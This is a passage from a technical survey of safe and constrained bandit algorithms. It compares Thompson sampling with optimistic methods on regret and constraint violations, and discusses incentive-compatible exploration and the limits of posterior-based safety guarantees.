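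They first tested TS-ASC on 1,000 simulated problems with 100 arms. They compared it with two adaptations of the optimistic method of Kazerouni and colleagues, one with a cumulative constraint and one with a per-round constraint. The cumulative version had low regret, but at larger values of α it violated the per-round constraint more than 40% of the time, because it offset bad rounds with good ones. The per-round version never violated the constraint but hardly departed from the baseline. TS-ASC had far lower regret than the baseline and only occasional violations. In the last 100 rounds, the average value of the protected outcome was 22% above the baseline's for α = 0.1 and 31% above it for α = 0.001.

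For the video uploads, the learner received 39 features, including the type of device, the connection and the file size, and chose one of four qualities from 360p to 1080p. A small neural network reduced the features to four numbers, and a Gaussian process used these to estimate the chance of success and the uncertainty of that estimate. The reward was 0 for a failed upload, 1 for a successful one at 360p, and slightly more for successful ones at higher qualities, with at most 1.12 for 1080p.

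Even these small differences can lead to risky choices. Suppose an upload succeeds 95% of the time at 360p and 86% at 1080p. With the largest bonuses, the expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.963, so ordinary Thompson sampling would usually end up choosing 1080p. If the existing policy chooses 360p and α is 2%, TS-ASC requires a success rate of at least 93.1% and would reject 1080p once it had estimated the rates accurately.

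Daulton and colleagues tried many combinations of bonuses and α in A/B tests against the existing policy. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling lowered the overall success rate. Many versions of TS-ASC raised both the success rate and the share of 1080p videos uploaded at full quality. When α was close to zero, the success rate didn't fall even with a large bonus for 1080p, but with a larger α it could. Daulton and colleagues suggest setting α lower than the company would actually tolerate, to make violations less likely.

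The limit applies to each upload because a limit on the average could hide worse service for some groups, such as users who upload high-quality videos. The A/B results, however, compare average success rates. They show that the service became more reliable overall under many of the settings, but not whether it became less reliable for particular users.

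## Which approach has lower regret and fewer violations?

Total violation depends mainly on whether a method uses hard or soft enforcement, and much less on whether it explores with an optimistic bonus or a random draw. Under hard enforcement, optimistic and sampling methods both play only actions that pass the pessimistic test, so with high probability neither violates a constraint. Under soft enforcement, total violation grows like √T for both. Optimistic methods have smaller regret bounds, but sampling methods are much easier to compute.

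### The bounds side by side

The table covers linear problems with a safety limit in every round. Its bounds, from Gangrade and Saligrama, omit logarithms and terms that hardly grow with T. Δ is the reward gap between x* and an action with a positive safety margin, and Γ is that action's margin.

| Method | Explores by | Assumption | Regret | Violation total | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
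| Larger bonus, exact | Optimism | Known safe action | (1 + Δ/Γ) d√T | 0 | NP-hard |
| Larger bonus, relaxed | Optimism | Known safe action | (1 + Δ/Γ) d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 2d cone programs |
| Safe-LTS | Sampling | Known safe action | (1 + Δ/Γ) d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 1 cone program |
| S-COLTS | Sampling | Known safe action | (1 + Δ/Γ) d^(3/2)√T | 0 | 1 linear program |
| DOSS | Optimism | Some action is safe | d√T | d√T | NP-hard |
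| E-COLTS | Sampling | Some action has a positive margin | (1 + Δ/Γ) d^(3/2)√T, for the best such action | d^(3/2)√T | 1 linear program |
| R-COLTS | Sampling | Some action is safe | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | Order ln t linear programs |

For d = 9, the sampling bounds are three times as large as the exact optimistic ones, because they scale with d^(3/2) = 27 rather than d = 9. Relaxing an optimistic method to make it practical increases its bound by the same factor. Among hard-enforcement methods that are practical to run on a general convex action set, the sampling and optimistic bounds therefore match, but sampling needs less computation.

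The tie holds only for some action sets. If a trial gives each patient one of a few drugs at an adjustable dose, an exact optimistic method only has to compare a few doses per drug, so it achieves its smaller regret bound without extra computation.

Hutchinson and colleagues improve the bound further for such trials with Safe-PE (safe phased elimination), which runs in phases, each twice as long as the last. Within a phase, the learner always plays the action it is most uncertain about. After each phase, it drops the drugs that look clearly worse and raises the permitted doses of the others. Its regret is of order √(dT)/c², up to logarithmic factors, as long as the number of drugs is far below 2^d. For a limit of fixed size, this is smaller than the general optimistic bound by a factor of √d.

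A smaller regret bound doesn't guarantee lower regret. Hutchinson and colleagues simulated a problem with ten drugs and d = 10, where the dependence on d favors Safe-PE's bound by a factor of about 3.2. Their directional optimism method still clearly outperformed Safe-PE.

### Where the extra √d comes from

The sampling bound is larger because the learner chooses its action after seeing the draw. If an action is fixed in advance, a draw with standard Gaussian noise changes its predicted reward by about β_t s_t(x). But the learner picks the action with the highest sampled reward, which tends to be one whose reward the draw has raised. In nine dimensions the noise vector has a length of about 3, so the draw can raise the predicted reward of an action that points in the same direction by about 3β_t s_t(x). An optimistic learner adds exactly β_t s_t(x) to the predicted reward of every action.

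The relaxed optimistic methods have regret bounds larger by a factor of √d because the corners of their flat-sided confidence region are √d times as far from the estimate as the ellipsoid's boundary. As a result, the learner overrates some actions by up to three times the confidence width.

Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, tried to bring the two approaches closer together in problems without safety limits. Their method, absolute Thompson sampling, gives each action the score

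θ̂_tᵀx + √(π/2) β_t |xᵀV_t^(−1/2)η_t|.

The absolute value prevents the draw from lowering an action's score. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), so the factor √(π/2) makes any fixed action's average bonus equal to the optimistic bonus β_t s_t(x). The learner only has to solve two linear problems per round, one with η_t and one with −η_t, and play the better solution.

This makes the proof much simpler. The chosen action's score is, on average, at least as high as the best optimistic score, so the proof doesn't need to handle rounds with too pessimistic a draw separately. But the regret bound is still of order d^(3/2)√T, because the bonus has the right average only for an action chosen before the draw.

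Kitamura and colleagues also propose taking the largest of several absolute perturbations and rescaling it. As the number of perturbations grows, the score approaches the optimistic score, whose bound has no extra √d. A moderate number worked well in their experiments, but they leave open whether any finite number gives a better guarantee. R-COLTS also keeps the most favourable of several samples, but each sample uses the full enlarged noise, so its bound still has the extra √d.

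### Whether the larger noise is necessary

The theory of linear Thompson sampling uses noise much wider than an ordinary posterior, but practitioners often use less, which can be risky. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) describes problems constructed by Hamidi and Bayati (2023) and by Zhang (2022) in which linear Thompson sampling without the wider noise has regret proportional to T. Each problem contains a "trap" arm, which loses reward every time the learner plays it and provides no information.

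A simplified example shows how a learner can get trapped. Suppose a trial gives each patient either no drug, with a reward of exactly 0, or a fixed mixture of drugs with a positive average reward. Unlucky early results leave the estimate of the mixture's average reward four posterior standard deviations below zero. With ordinary noise, the learner tries the mixture about once in 32,000 rounds. In the other rounds, it gives no drug and learns nothing about the mixture. If the noise is three times as wide, the learner tries the mixture about once in 11 rounds and soon corrects its estimate.

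An estimation error of four standard deviations is extremely rare for a single number but not in high dimensions. With d = 16, the total error is typically about that large, so the estimate for some mixture is usually that far off. Safety constraints can also prevent learning, because under hard enforcement the known safe action may be "no treatment", which provides no information about any drug.

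For some action sets, however, the larger noise is unnecessary. Abeille and colleagues prove that ordinary linear Thompson sampling has regret of order d√T ln T when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that its boundary is curved everywhere and has no corners, like that of a ball. Without safety limits, no method can improve on order d√T in the worst case over a sphere, so this rate is the best possible on a ball, up to logarithmic factors. This result is an exception to Gangrade and Saligrama's remark that every known efficient method for linear bandits loses a factor of √d.

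Curvature helps because it lets the learner explore while losing little reward. On a unit ball, the best action points in the same direction as the reward vector. If the draw rotates the action by 0.1 radians, the action loses only 0.5% of the reward, but its sideways component is about 10% of its length and provides information about a new direction. Even a draw that isn't optimistic therefore helps the learner. On a box, the best action is a corner, and a small change in the draw usually leaves the learner at the same corner.

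The theorem doesn't cover safety constraints because it assumes that the set of allowed actions has no edges. A linear safety limit cuts a flat side into a ball, which creates an edge where the flat and curved sides meet. The proof also assumes that the learner can move away from zero in every direction, which is impossible if the actions are doses that can't be negative. Abeille and colleagues suspect that this second assumption isn't essential. For now, the evidence on regret for a learner that reduces its noise under a safety limit comes from simulations.

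### The price of zero violations

Under hard enforcement, the regret bounds of both approaches contain the factor 1 + Δ/Γ, where Δ and Γ are the reward gap and safety margin of the known safe action. If this action earns 0.5 less than the best action, the factor is 6 with a margin of 0.1 and 51 with a margin of 0.01. This factor can affect the bound far more than the choice between optimism and sampling, which in nine dimensions changes the bound by only a factor of three.

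The ratio can be read as the reward a learner gives up for each unit of cost it stays below the limit. Suppose the best action is exactly at the limit, the margin is 0.1, and moving from the safe action to the best one raises the cost by 0.1 and the reward by 0.5. A learner that stays 0.01 below the limit, in case its cost estimate is wrong, then gives up 0.05 in reward. If the margin were 0.01, staying 0.01 below the limit would give up the whole 0.5. The distance the learner has to keep from the limit is proportional to its uncertainty about the cost, and these uncertainties add up to order √T over the run.

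The ratio of gap to margin also matters when the learner can choose between several known safe actions. A placebo with a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 gives a factor of 6. An established drug with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.02 gives a factor of 11. The drug is better for the patients who receive it, but its smaller margin leaves the learner less room to explore.

The regret bounds for DOSS and R-COLTS don't include this margin-dependent factor because these methods don't choose actions conservatively to avoid violations. Their uncertainty about costs adds to the violation total instead. With a margin of 0.01, the choice is between a regret bound 51 times as large and a violation total of order √T. Which is better depends on how harmful a violation is, which a regret bound doesn't measure.

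### What no method can avoid

Two lower bounds apply to both optimism and sampling. Pacchiano and colleagues showed in 2021 that hard enforcement makes regret of order Δ/Γ² unavoidable, where Δ is the reward gap and Γ is the safety margin. To move away from the known safe action, the learner has to measure the constrained quantity to within about Γ. If the measurement noise has standard deviation 1, this takes about 1/Γ² rounds, each of which loses about Δ. For a gap of 0.5, the total loss is about 50 when the margin is 0.1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. Their later lower bound has a constant of 1/21, so it guarantees only about a twentieth of these losses.

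Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed that regret and total violation can't both grow more slowly than √T. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, this holds even for bounds tailored to a particular problem. Under hard enforcement, total violation is zero, so regret must grow at least like √T. DOSS can have much lower regret on polytopes only because its total violation grows like √T.

Neither result proves that the factor 1 + Δ/Γ has to multiply √T. Gangrade and Saligrama say only that it appears in all known bounds for hard enforcement. With a single drug, the factor seems hard to avoid when the best dose is at the limit, since the only way to stay below the limit is to reduce the dose. With several drugs, the learner might be able to stay below the limit by changing the mixture, which could lose less reward than moving back towards the safe action.

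### Safe-LTS against three optimistic methods

Moradipari and colleagues compared Safe-LTS with three optimistic methods in runs of 10,000 rounds. The naive version plays the action in the pessimistic safe set with the highest ordinary optimistic reward. The inflated version does the same but multiplies its reward bonus by 1 + 2LS/c, the factor by which Safe-LTS enlarges its noise. The third, Safe-LUCB, begins with a phase of random exploration.

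The main comparison tested Safe-LTS against only the naive version and Safe-LUCB, averaging results over 30 random problems. Safe-LTS had the lowest average regret, and its results varied much less between problems. Moradipari and colleagues report that Safe-LTS always did better than the naive version. This is weak evidence that sampling is better than optimism in general, because the naive version can get stuck on a familiar action.

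Safe-LUCB was a stronger competitor, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Moradipari and colleagues ran it in the relaxed form to keep the computation manageable, and this form explores more than an exact version would. They also compared the two methods on a single problem where the best action was exactly at the limit. Safe-LTS did better there too, as the regret bounds suggest.

The inflated version is the fairest comparison for Safe-LTS. Moradipari and colleagues show one problem where the inflated version's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds while Safe-LTS did well, but on randomly generated problems the inflated version often had lower regret. They don't state how many of these random problems they ran.

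The one bad result doesn't show that the inflated version fails in the long run. The problem has θ = (0.5766, −0.1899), μ = (0.2138, −0.0020) and a limit of only 0.0615. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and S is the true length of θ, the bonus multiplier is about 29. Moradipari and colleagues had no regret bound for the inflated version, but Hutchinson and colleagues later proved that a multiplier of this form gives regret of order d√T. With a multiplier of 29, that bound exceeds the largest possible regret after 10,000 rounds, so nearly linear regret over that period is consistent with √T growth later.

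The experiments favour Safe-LTS over two optimistic methods with known weaknesses, but not clearly over the best optimistic method tested. All the problems were small and synthetic, and the researchers were testing their own method. If the 30 problems came from the same distribution as those in the comparison with the oracle, the limit changed the best action in only about 12 of them. The paper reports regret but no violation counts, so readers can't confirm that the methods were equally safe in practice.

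Later experiments don't settle the question. In their main simulations, Hutchinson and colleagues compared two optimistic methods, directional optimism and the larger bonus. Over 30 trials with limits between 0.25 and 1, directional optimism had lower average regret. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, average regret was similar, and the larger bonus gave more consistent results. Gangrade and Saligrama compared two sampling methods, S-COLTS and Safe-LTS. Comparing directional optimism with S-COLTS would be a better test of the two approaches, but none of these experiments does so.

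Thompson sampling did better than optimism in simulations by Chen and colleagues and by Ferreira and colleagues, but those simulations used finite lists of arms or prices, where the extra √d isn't an issue.

### Exploring without a bonus or a posterior

A third approach, SquareCB (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020), estimates the loss of each arm with any suitable regression method and gives more probability to arms with lower estimates. It uses neither a bonus nor a posterior sample. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) add a limit on expected cost in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*.

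Each arm gets a score equal to its estimated loss plus a weight w times its estimated cost. With K arms, every arm except the one with the lowest score has probability

1/(K + γ(its score − the lowest score)),

and the arm with the lowest score gets the rest. A larger γ means less exploration. The exploration incentive is this minimum share of probability. It depends on how much worse an arm looks, and not on how uncertain the learner is about it, so the method needs no confidence region and can use a neural network as easily as a linear model.

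The learner chooses the smallest weight w that brings the estimated expected cost down to the limit. Take the earlier example with a limit of 1/3, and let the loss be 1 minus the reward. Arm A then has a loss of 0.5 and no cost, and arm B has no loss and a cost of 1. Suppose the estimates are correct and γ is 20. With w = 0, the learner would play B with probability 11/12, for an expected cost of about 0.92. With w = 0.55, B's score is 0.05 higher than A's, so the learner plays B with probability 1/(2 + 20 × 0.05) = 1/3, and the expected cost equals the limit.

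Unlike the resource prices of Deb and colleagues, this weight depends only on the current estimates. Earlier methods adjust the weight after each round, so cautious rounds can offset later violations. Pandit and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order √(KTE)/Γ and total violation is at most of order √(KTE), where E is the total error of the regression method and Γ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the safety constraint. The algorithm needs Γ, or a lower bound on it, as input because it caps the weight at 2/Γ.

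The violation total adds up the excess cost only in rounds above the limit, but it calculates that excess from the expected cost of the learner's random choice instead of the cost of the arm it plays. In the example, the total would be zero even though the learner plays B, which is 2/3 over the limit, in a third of the rounds. Using the cost of the arms played would give about 2,200 over 10,000 rounds. The guarantee is therefore weaker than soft enforcement in the table.

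Pandit and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control problems, with ten runs each. In one, the learner chose among six controllers that fly a small drone to a height of one metre, with a limit of 1.75 cm on average overshoot. In the other, it chose among eight thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit on average discomfort. The method's violation total was 6 to 9 times lower than those of two earlier methods that adjust the weight after each round. On the drone problem, its final regret was 57, compared with 94 and 88 for the earlier methods.

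The margin mattered here too. No choice of controllers could bring the average overshoot below about 0.44 cm, so when Pandit and colleagues tightened the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, they left almost no margin, and the method's regret over 20,000 rounds rose from 2 to 104. In a separate test on the building, they capped the weight at 0.1, which was far too low, and average discomfort stayed at almost three times the limit for the whole run.

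The paper doesn't compare the method with Thompson sampling or with an optimistic method. The method's main advantage over both is that it works with almost any regression model. For linear problems with a strict limit on every action, it has no comparable guarantee.

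## Can Thompson sampling persuade people to explore?

The methods so far assume that the learner can carry out any action it chooses, but a website or a doctor can often only recommend one. Each person wants the best result for themselves, so they have little reason to try an uncertain option for the benefit of later users. If they all refuse, the learner never collects data on that option.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) studies how a platform can persuade people to explore by using information instead of money. In each round a new person arrives, sees only a recommended arm, chooses an arm and receives its reward. The platform observes the reward, but later arrivals don't. Everyone starts with the same prior and knows the platform's algorithm.

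The recommendations are Bayesian incentive-compatible if following them is always at least as good, on average, as doing anything else. If r_i is the average reward of arm i, this means that

E[r_i − r_j | the platform recommends i in round t] ≥ 0

for every round t, every arm i that the platform might recommend and every other arm j, assuming that earlier users followed their recommendations.

This incentive differs from the exploration incentive inside an algorithm. Thompson sampling favours uncertain arms because its posterior samples vary widely for them, but that variation gives the person no reason to agree to try them.

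Compatibility also protects users, because each person's expected reward is at least that of the arm that looked best at the start. This resembles a baseline constraint that applies in every round with no tolerance, except that it averages over the prior. Mansour and colleagues point out that paying patients to join a trial may attract mainly poorer patients, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

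### Why the first person refuses

Suppose people's prior for arm A's success rate is Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.6, and their prior for arm B's is an independent Beta(1, 1), with mean 0.5. With no data, Thompson sampling recommends B 40% of the time. The draw is independent of the true success rates, so the person learns nothing about either arm from the recommendation. Someone told to take B still expects 0.5 from B and 0.6 from A, so they refuse.

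Now suppose the platform has n results from each arm, which the person hasn't seen. A recommendation of B then suggests that the results favoured B. The person's expected success rates become

(0.75n + 1)/(n + 2) for B and (0.5n + 3)/(n + 5) for A.

The numbers 0.75 and 0.5 are the average success rates of B and A in the cases where B really is better. As n grows, the expectations move from the prior means towards these values:

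| Results from each arm | Expected from B | Expected from A | Gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.571 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.533 | 0.175 |

One result from each arm makes the person indifferent, and two give them a reason to follow the recommendation.

### How many samples are enough

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, prove a general version of this result for independent priors. Suppose a compatible method has collected N samples of every arm by a round fixed in advance. Thompson sampling is compatible from then on if

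N ≥ C ln(1/δ)/ε².

Here δ is the smallest prior probability that any arm is the best, and ε is the smallest value of E[r_i − r_j]₊ over all pairs of arms, which measures how much one arm can be expected to beat another. C is an unspecified constant. In the example, δ is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, so the theorem requires about 92C samples of each arm, although one sample of each is enough.

The proof starts with a platform that knows the true success rates and recommends arm i only when it is the best. If arm i is the best with probability δ_i, its expected advantage over arm j is at least εδ_i, where rounds without this recommendation count as zero. Thompson sampling recommends arm i equally often but relies on estimates. Errors in these estimates can reduce the advantage by an amount of order δ_i√(ln(1/δ_i)/N), so the advantage remains positive if the number of samples N is large enough.

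The first step needs independent priors, because under them, learning that B beats the third arm can only raise B's expected lead over A. Without independence, B might be far better than A only when a third arm is better still, and barely better than A when B is the best of the three. A recommendation of B would then imply only a small expected gain over A.

Independence also means that once Thompson sampling is compatible, it stays compatible as more data arrive. If all arms also have the same prior mean, it is compatible from the first round, without any initial samples.

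The platform must fix the switching round in advance because the timing could otherwise reveal information. For example, if it kept testing an arm longer when the results were good, a person who knew the algorithm might infer from the round number that a recommended arm had done badly.

Mansour and colleagues had shown how to make any bandit algorithm compatible, but their conversion multiplies the algorithm's Bayesian regret by a constant that depends on the prior. With Thompson sampling, the extra regret is at most the number of initial rounds.

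### Where the first samples come from

The platform can collect the first samples by hiding a little exploration among recommendations that people would want to follow. In the example, it recommends A to the first two people. If A fails both times, which happens with probability 20%, A's expected success rate falls to 0.43 and the platform recommends B to the third person.

In the other 80% of cases, A's expected success rate is 0.64 on average, but the platform still recommends B one time in eight. A third person told to take B doesn't know which case applies. There is a 20% chance that the platform recommends B because A failed twice, in which case B's expected success rate is 0.07 higher than A's, and a 10% chance that it recommends B to explore, in which case B's is 0.14 lower. The expected gain and loss cancel exactly, so the person is willing to take B. The platform tests B 30% of the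 time instead of 20%, but if it explored any more often, the person would refuse.

Sellke and Slivkins speed this up with a method called Exponential Exploration. If the platform has already tested B, it can recommend B when the results are good. These recommendations are better than they need to be to persuade people, so the platform can explore more often when it hasn't yet tested B. The probability that it has tested B therefore grows by a constant factor in each phase until it reaches 1. With the cautious settings in their proof, this probability would start at about 0.2% in the example and grow by a factor of 1.01 per phase, so reaching 1 would take about 625 phases. Each phase lasts at least as many rounds as the number of samples the platform wants from each arm.

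The cost depends mainly on how strongly people believe that one arm is worse. To be sure of testing B within T rounds, the platform has to recommend B at least once even when B is worse, and it can recommend B at most T times when B is better. Compatibility therefore requires

T ≥ E[r_A − r_B]₊ / E[r_B − r_A]₊.

In the example, this is only 2. Suppose instead that people's beliefs about the two success rates are normal distributions with the same means, 0.6 and 0.5. If both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the platform needs at least 41 rounds. If both have a standard deviation of 0.02, it needs about 70,000 rounds to be sure of testing B even once. Strong beliefs about a single well-known arm increase the number of rounds much less, provided that people are unsure about the others.

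People won't try some arms unless they are paid. If everyone were certain that A succeeds exactly 60% of the time, no result from A could make it look worse than B, so nobody would try B.

The number of initial rounds grows only polynomially with the number of arms if every arm could turn out better than the highest prior mean. If some arm can't, the number of rounds may grow exponentially, because people would try that arm only if many other arms had all turned out worse than expected.

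A platform could also buy the initial samples. For Beta priors that aren't too concentrated, the number of samples needed per arm grows only logarithmically with the number of arms. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a restaurant website could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to subsidise its first visits.

### Linear and combinatorial actions

In a linear bandit, actions share the same unknown parameter vector θ, so their rewards aren't independent. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) instead assumes that θ is uniformly distributed over a convex region that isn't too elongated. Thompson sampling is then incentive compatible once the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix is of order d⁴, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the shape of the region and the spacing of the actions. Collecting enough data to reach that eigenvalue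 would typically take about d times that number of samples, or order d⁵.

Without independence, Thompson sampling can also stop being compatible. Sellke gives an example with two unknown parameters, each with a standard normal prior, and the actions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6). All three have a prior mean reward of zero, so any recommendation is compatible in round 1. But in round 2, a person told to take (1, 0) would expect a higher reward from (1.8, 0.6). If the platform tested one of the first two actions in round 1, it learned only about the first parameter. A recommendation of (1, 0) then raises the person's estimate of that parameter, which increases the expected reward of (1.8, 0.6) by 1.8 times as much as that of (1, 0).

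The number of rounds needed to collect the initial data can grow exponentially with d. Sellke proves this for a set of actions with corners, where the same corner usually still looks best after a little new information, so people have no reason to try another direction.

*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) shows that the initial phase takes only polynomially many rounds when the action set is a ball. Because a ball has no corners, even weak evidence shifts the best action slightly, just as a small change in the draw does in ordinary Thompson sampling. The platform first recommends an action that points very slightly in an unexplored direction, uses the results to double that component, and repeats. Even if the component starts out exponentially small in d, the number of doublings is only proportional to d.

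*Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) studies recommendations that combine several items, such as the pieces of an outfit. The platform observes a separate reward for each item it recommends, and beliefs about different items are independent. Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible once each item has been sampled a number of times that is polynomial in the number of items, d. The paper's methods for collecting those samples may need exponentially many rounds, with an exponent of order d in a standard special case and d³ in general. Sellke later gave a method whose bound on the number of rounds is a polynomial in d divided by a measure of how easily the platform can persuade people to try the item that is hardest to get them to try.

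Other standard algorithms can also be compatible. Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling*, prove similar results for UCB and greedy methods with enough initial data, although they consider posterior sampling the better approach. They also extend posterior sampling to users whose preferences the platform can't see and to messages that contain more than a recommended arm.

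### What the platform assumes about its users

This persuasion depends on the platform knowing things that its users don't. Mansour and colleagues note that organisers of medical trials are allowed, and even encouraged, to withhold interim results. A platform that recommends restaurants may have less of an advantage, because customers can ask their friends about the food.

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) shows how such private information can stop exploration. In its example, each arm gives the same reward every time it is chosen. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while arm 2's is 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The first person chooses arm 1, which has the higher expected reward. Each later person has a 50% chance of privately seeing all past results.

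Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5. Anyone who has seen this will refuse arm 2, because they expect its reward to be 0.4. The platform doesn't know who has seen the results, so arm 1 is the only recommendation it can be sure everyone will follow. The platform therefore never finds out whether arm 2 gives a reward of 1, and users' average reward is 0.2 lower per round as a result.

The platform could still explore if it knew who had seen the results. Chakarov and colleagues also drop the requirement that everyone follow the recommendation. They assume only that people avoid an action if another is at least as good in every plausible case and better in some. Under this assumption, more general messages can achieve sublinear regret in the example, but no policy can do so in some other problems. This approach also allows for people who refuse when they are indifferent. In the two-arm example,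 such people would refuse B after one result from each arm, and the platform would need two.

The shared prior is another strong assumption. Mansour and colleagues have a version that needs only limited knowledge of people's beliefs, and *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) doesn't require the platform to know them at all. It uses algorithms with low swap regret, which means that switching from a given arm to any other in all the rounds when the algorithm recommended it would have gained little. A person who doesn't know their exact place in the queue can therefore expect to gain little by switching from the recommended arm.

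This requires people to be unsure of their place over a range of substantially more than √T rounds. According to Ramalingam and colleagues, customer number 113,495 would need to be unsure by roughly 500 places either way. They consider this a mild assumption, but people must also believe that each arm has a reasonable chance of being the best and that average rewards change slowly. The guarantee is only approximate, so a person might still gain slightly by refusing.

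The theory also requires users to work out what a recommendation implies about results they can't see, or to trust someone who has. Mansour and colleagues assume that people care only about expected reward, although the rewards can be redefined to count bad outcomes more heavily. Small mistakes matter less in Kalvit and colleagues' analysis, which allows people to follow recommendations that are very slightly worse than the alternative. Its guarantees also depend only on the initial data, so a later person can trust a recommendation even if earlier users ignored theirs.

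Finally, the platform has to commit to its algorithm, and users have to believe that commitment. In the two-arm example, the third person accepts B only because the platform explores no more than one time in eight when A looks better. A company that wanted more data, or earned a commission on B, would have a reason to explore more often, and a person who sees only their own recommendation couldn't tell.

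## How far can a safety guarantee based on a posterior be trusted?

A learner with a posterior can calculate how likely an action is to be safe. But when a method promises safety with 99% probability, the promise can mean at least three things:

- Fixed-truth safety: for any true costs that the assumptions allow, the chance of a violation during the run is at most 1%.
- Prior-average safety: the chance of a violation during the run is at most 1% on average over the prior, though it may be much higher for some true costs.
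- Per-round safety: in every round, the learner plays an action whose posterior probability of being safe is at least 99%.

Safe-LTS and S-COLTS get fixed-truth safety from confidence regions. Prior-average safety is the counterpart of Bayesian regret.

Suppose the limit on a drug's expected cost is 0.3, and the prior gives a 99% chance that the expected cost is 0.2 and a 1% chance that it is 0.4. A doctor who treats one patient with the drug meets the prior-average and per-round requirements. But if the true expected cost is 0.4, the treatment is certain to violate the limit, so the doctor doesn't meet the fixed-truth requirement.

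A per-round safety guarantee also gives less protection over a whole run as the run gets longer. With a correct prior, 99% safety per round allows 10 expected violations in 1,000 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the chance of no violations would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. In practice they often aren't independent, because the same unknown cost affects every round. If the doctor gave the drug to 1,000 patients without measuring anything, the expected number of violations would still be 10, but there would be a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. To keep the chance of any violation below 1% however the rounds depend on each other, the per-round risk must be at most 0.001%.

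The chosen probability can also be low. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) guarantees safety at each step with a chosen probability, and uses an optimistic safety test when that probability is below 0.5. With a normal posterior, an action that only just passes such a test is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The paper defends this for problems where many actions are safe anyway, because optimism lets the learner reach disconnected safe regions.

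### Confidence regions that are too narrow

Fixed-truth safety doesn't require a correct prior, but it does require a wide enough confidence region. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, a method for finding the best setting of a machine or a therapy from a few noisy measurements. SafeOpt doesn't use Thompson sampling, but like Safe-LTS it tries only settings that pass a pessimistic test. It models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting.

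Theory specifies how many standard deviations the learner must allow for error. Programmers usually find this number too large to be practical and use 2, 3 or 4 instead. With 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one test function. The model was right, since Fiedler and colleagues had generated the function from the same smoothness assumptions that the learner used. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of errors at a single setting, but the guarantee requires errors to stay within the margin at all settings and in all rounds.

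Another test used 100 generated functions, with 10,000 data sets drawn from each. On average, the two-standard-deviation band failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets, but the failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. The average is therefore far below the failure rate for the worst functions.

Using the correct width isn't easy either, because it depends on an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers can't currently derive this bound from what they typically know, so they can't ensure such algorithms are safe in practice. The linear methods have a simpler version of this problem, since they need a bound S on the length of μ. Fiedler and colleagues propose a method whose safety relies instead on a limit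 on how fast the function can change, which is easier to interpret physically.

### When the prior is wrong

Some methods assess safety directly from the posterior. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), for example, describes safe sets built from credible intervals, which depend on the prior. Prior-average and per-round safety both assume the prior is correct.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured how much reward Thompson sampling loses when it isn't. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the learner's prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the arms' average rewards differ by at most B, the expected loss over T rounds is at most

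2T²εB.

For ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 after 10 rounds. After 50 rounds it is 50, the most reward the learner could lose, so the bound is uninformative for longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss does grow like T²ε, in problems with many more arms than rounds.

Their proof first shows that using the wrong prior changes the probability of any event in the run by at most 2Tε, then that a changed run can lose at most TB in reward. They apply this only to reward, but the first step should also cover constraint violations. For a learner that bases each action on one posterior sample, if ε is 0.0001 and the run lasts 100 rounds, the chance of at least one violation would rise by at most 2 percentage points. This chance is still an average over the true prior, so the bound doesn't guarantee safety for a fixed value of the true parameters.

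The argument doesn't cover a learner that plays an action only if its posterior probability of being safe is at least 99%. A tiny change in the prior could raise that probability from 98.9% to 99.1%, and a learner that would never have played the action could then play it every time. Sampling avoids such jumps because a small change in the posterior changes the probability of playing each action only slightly.

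Total variation is also a poor measure of mistakes about rare dangers. If 1% of drugs have a dangerous side effect and the learner's prior gives this possibility zero probability, ε can be as small as 0.01. But Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the learner would continue to rule out the side effect no matter how much data it collected.

A learner can estimate the prior from earlier tasks. In a simulation with six arms and ten rounds per task, a learner that first explored for 5,000 tasks eventually performed about as well as one that knew the true prior. The exploring learner had to learn both the averages of the arms' rewards and how those rewards were correlated. Under a safety limit, those 5,000 exploratory tasks would need their own safety guarantee.

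### When the posterior is only approximate

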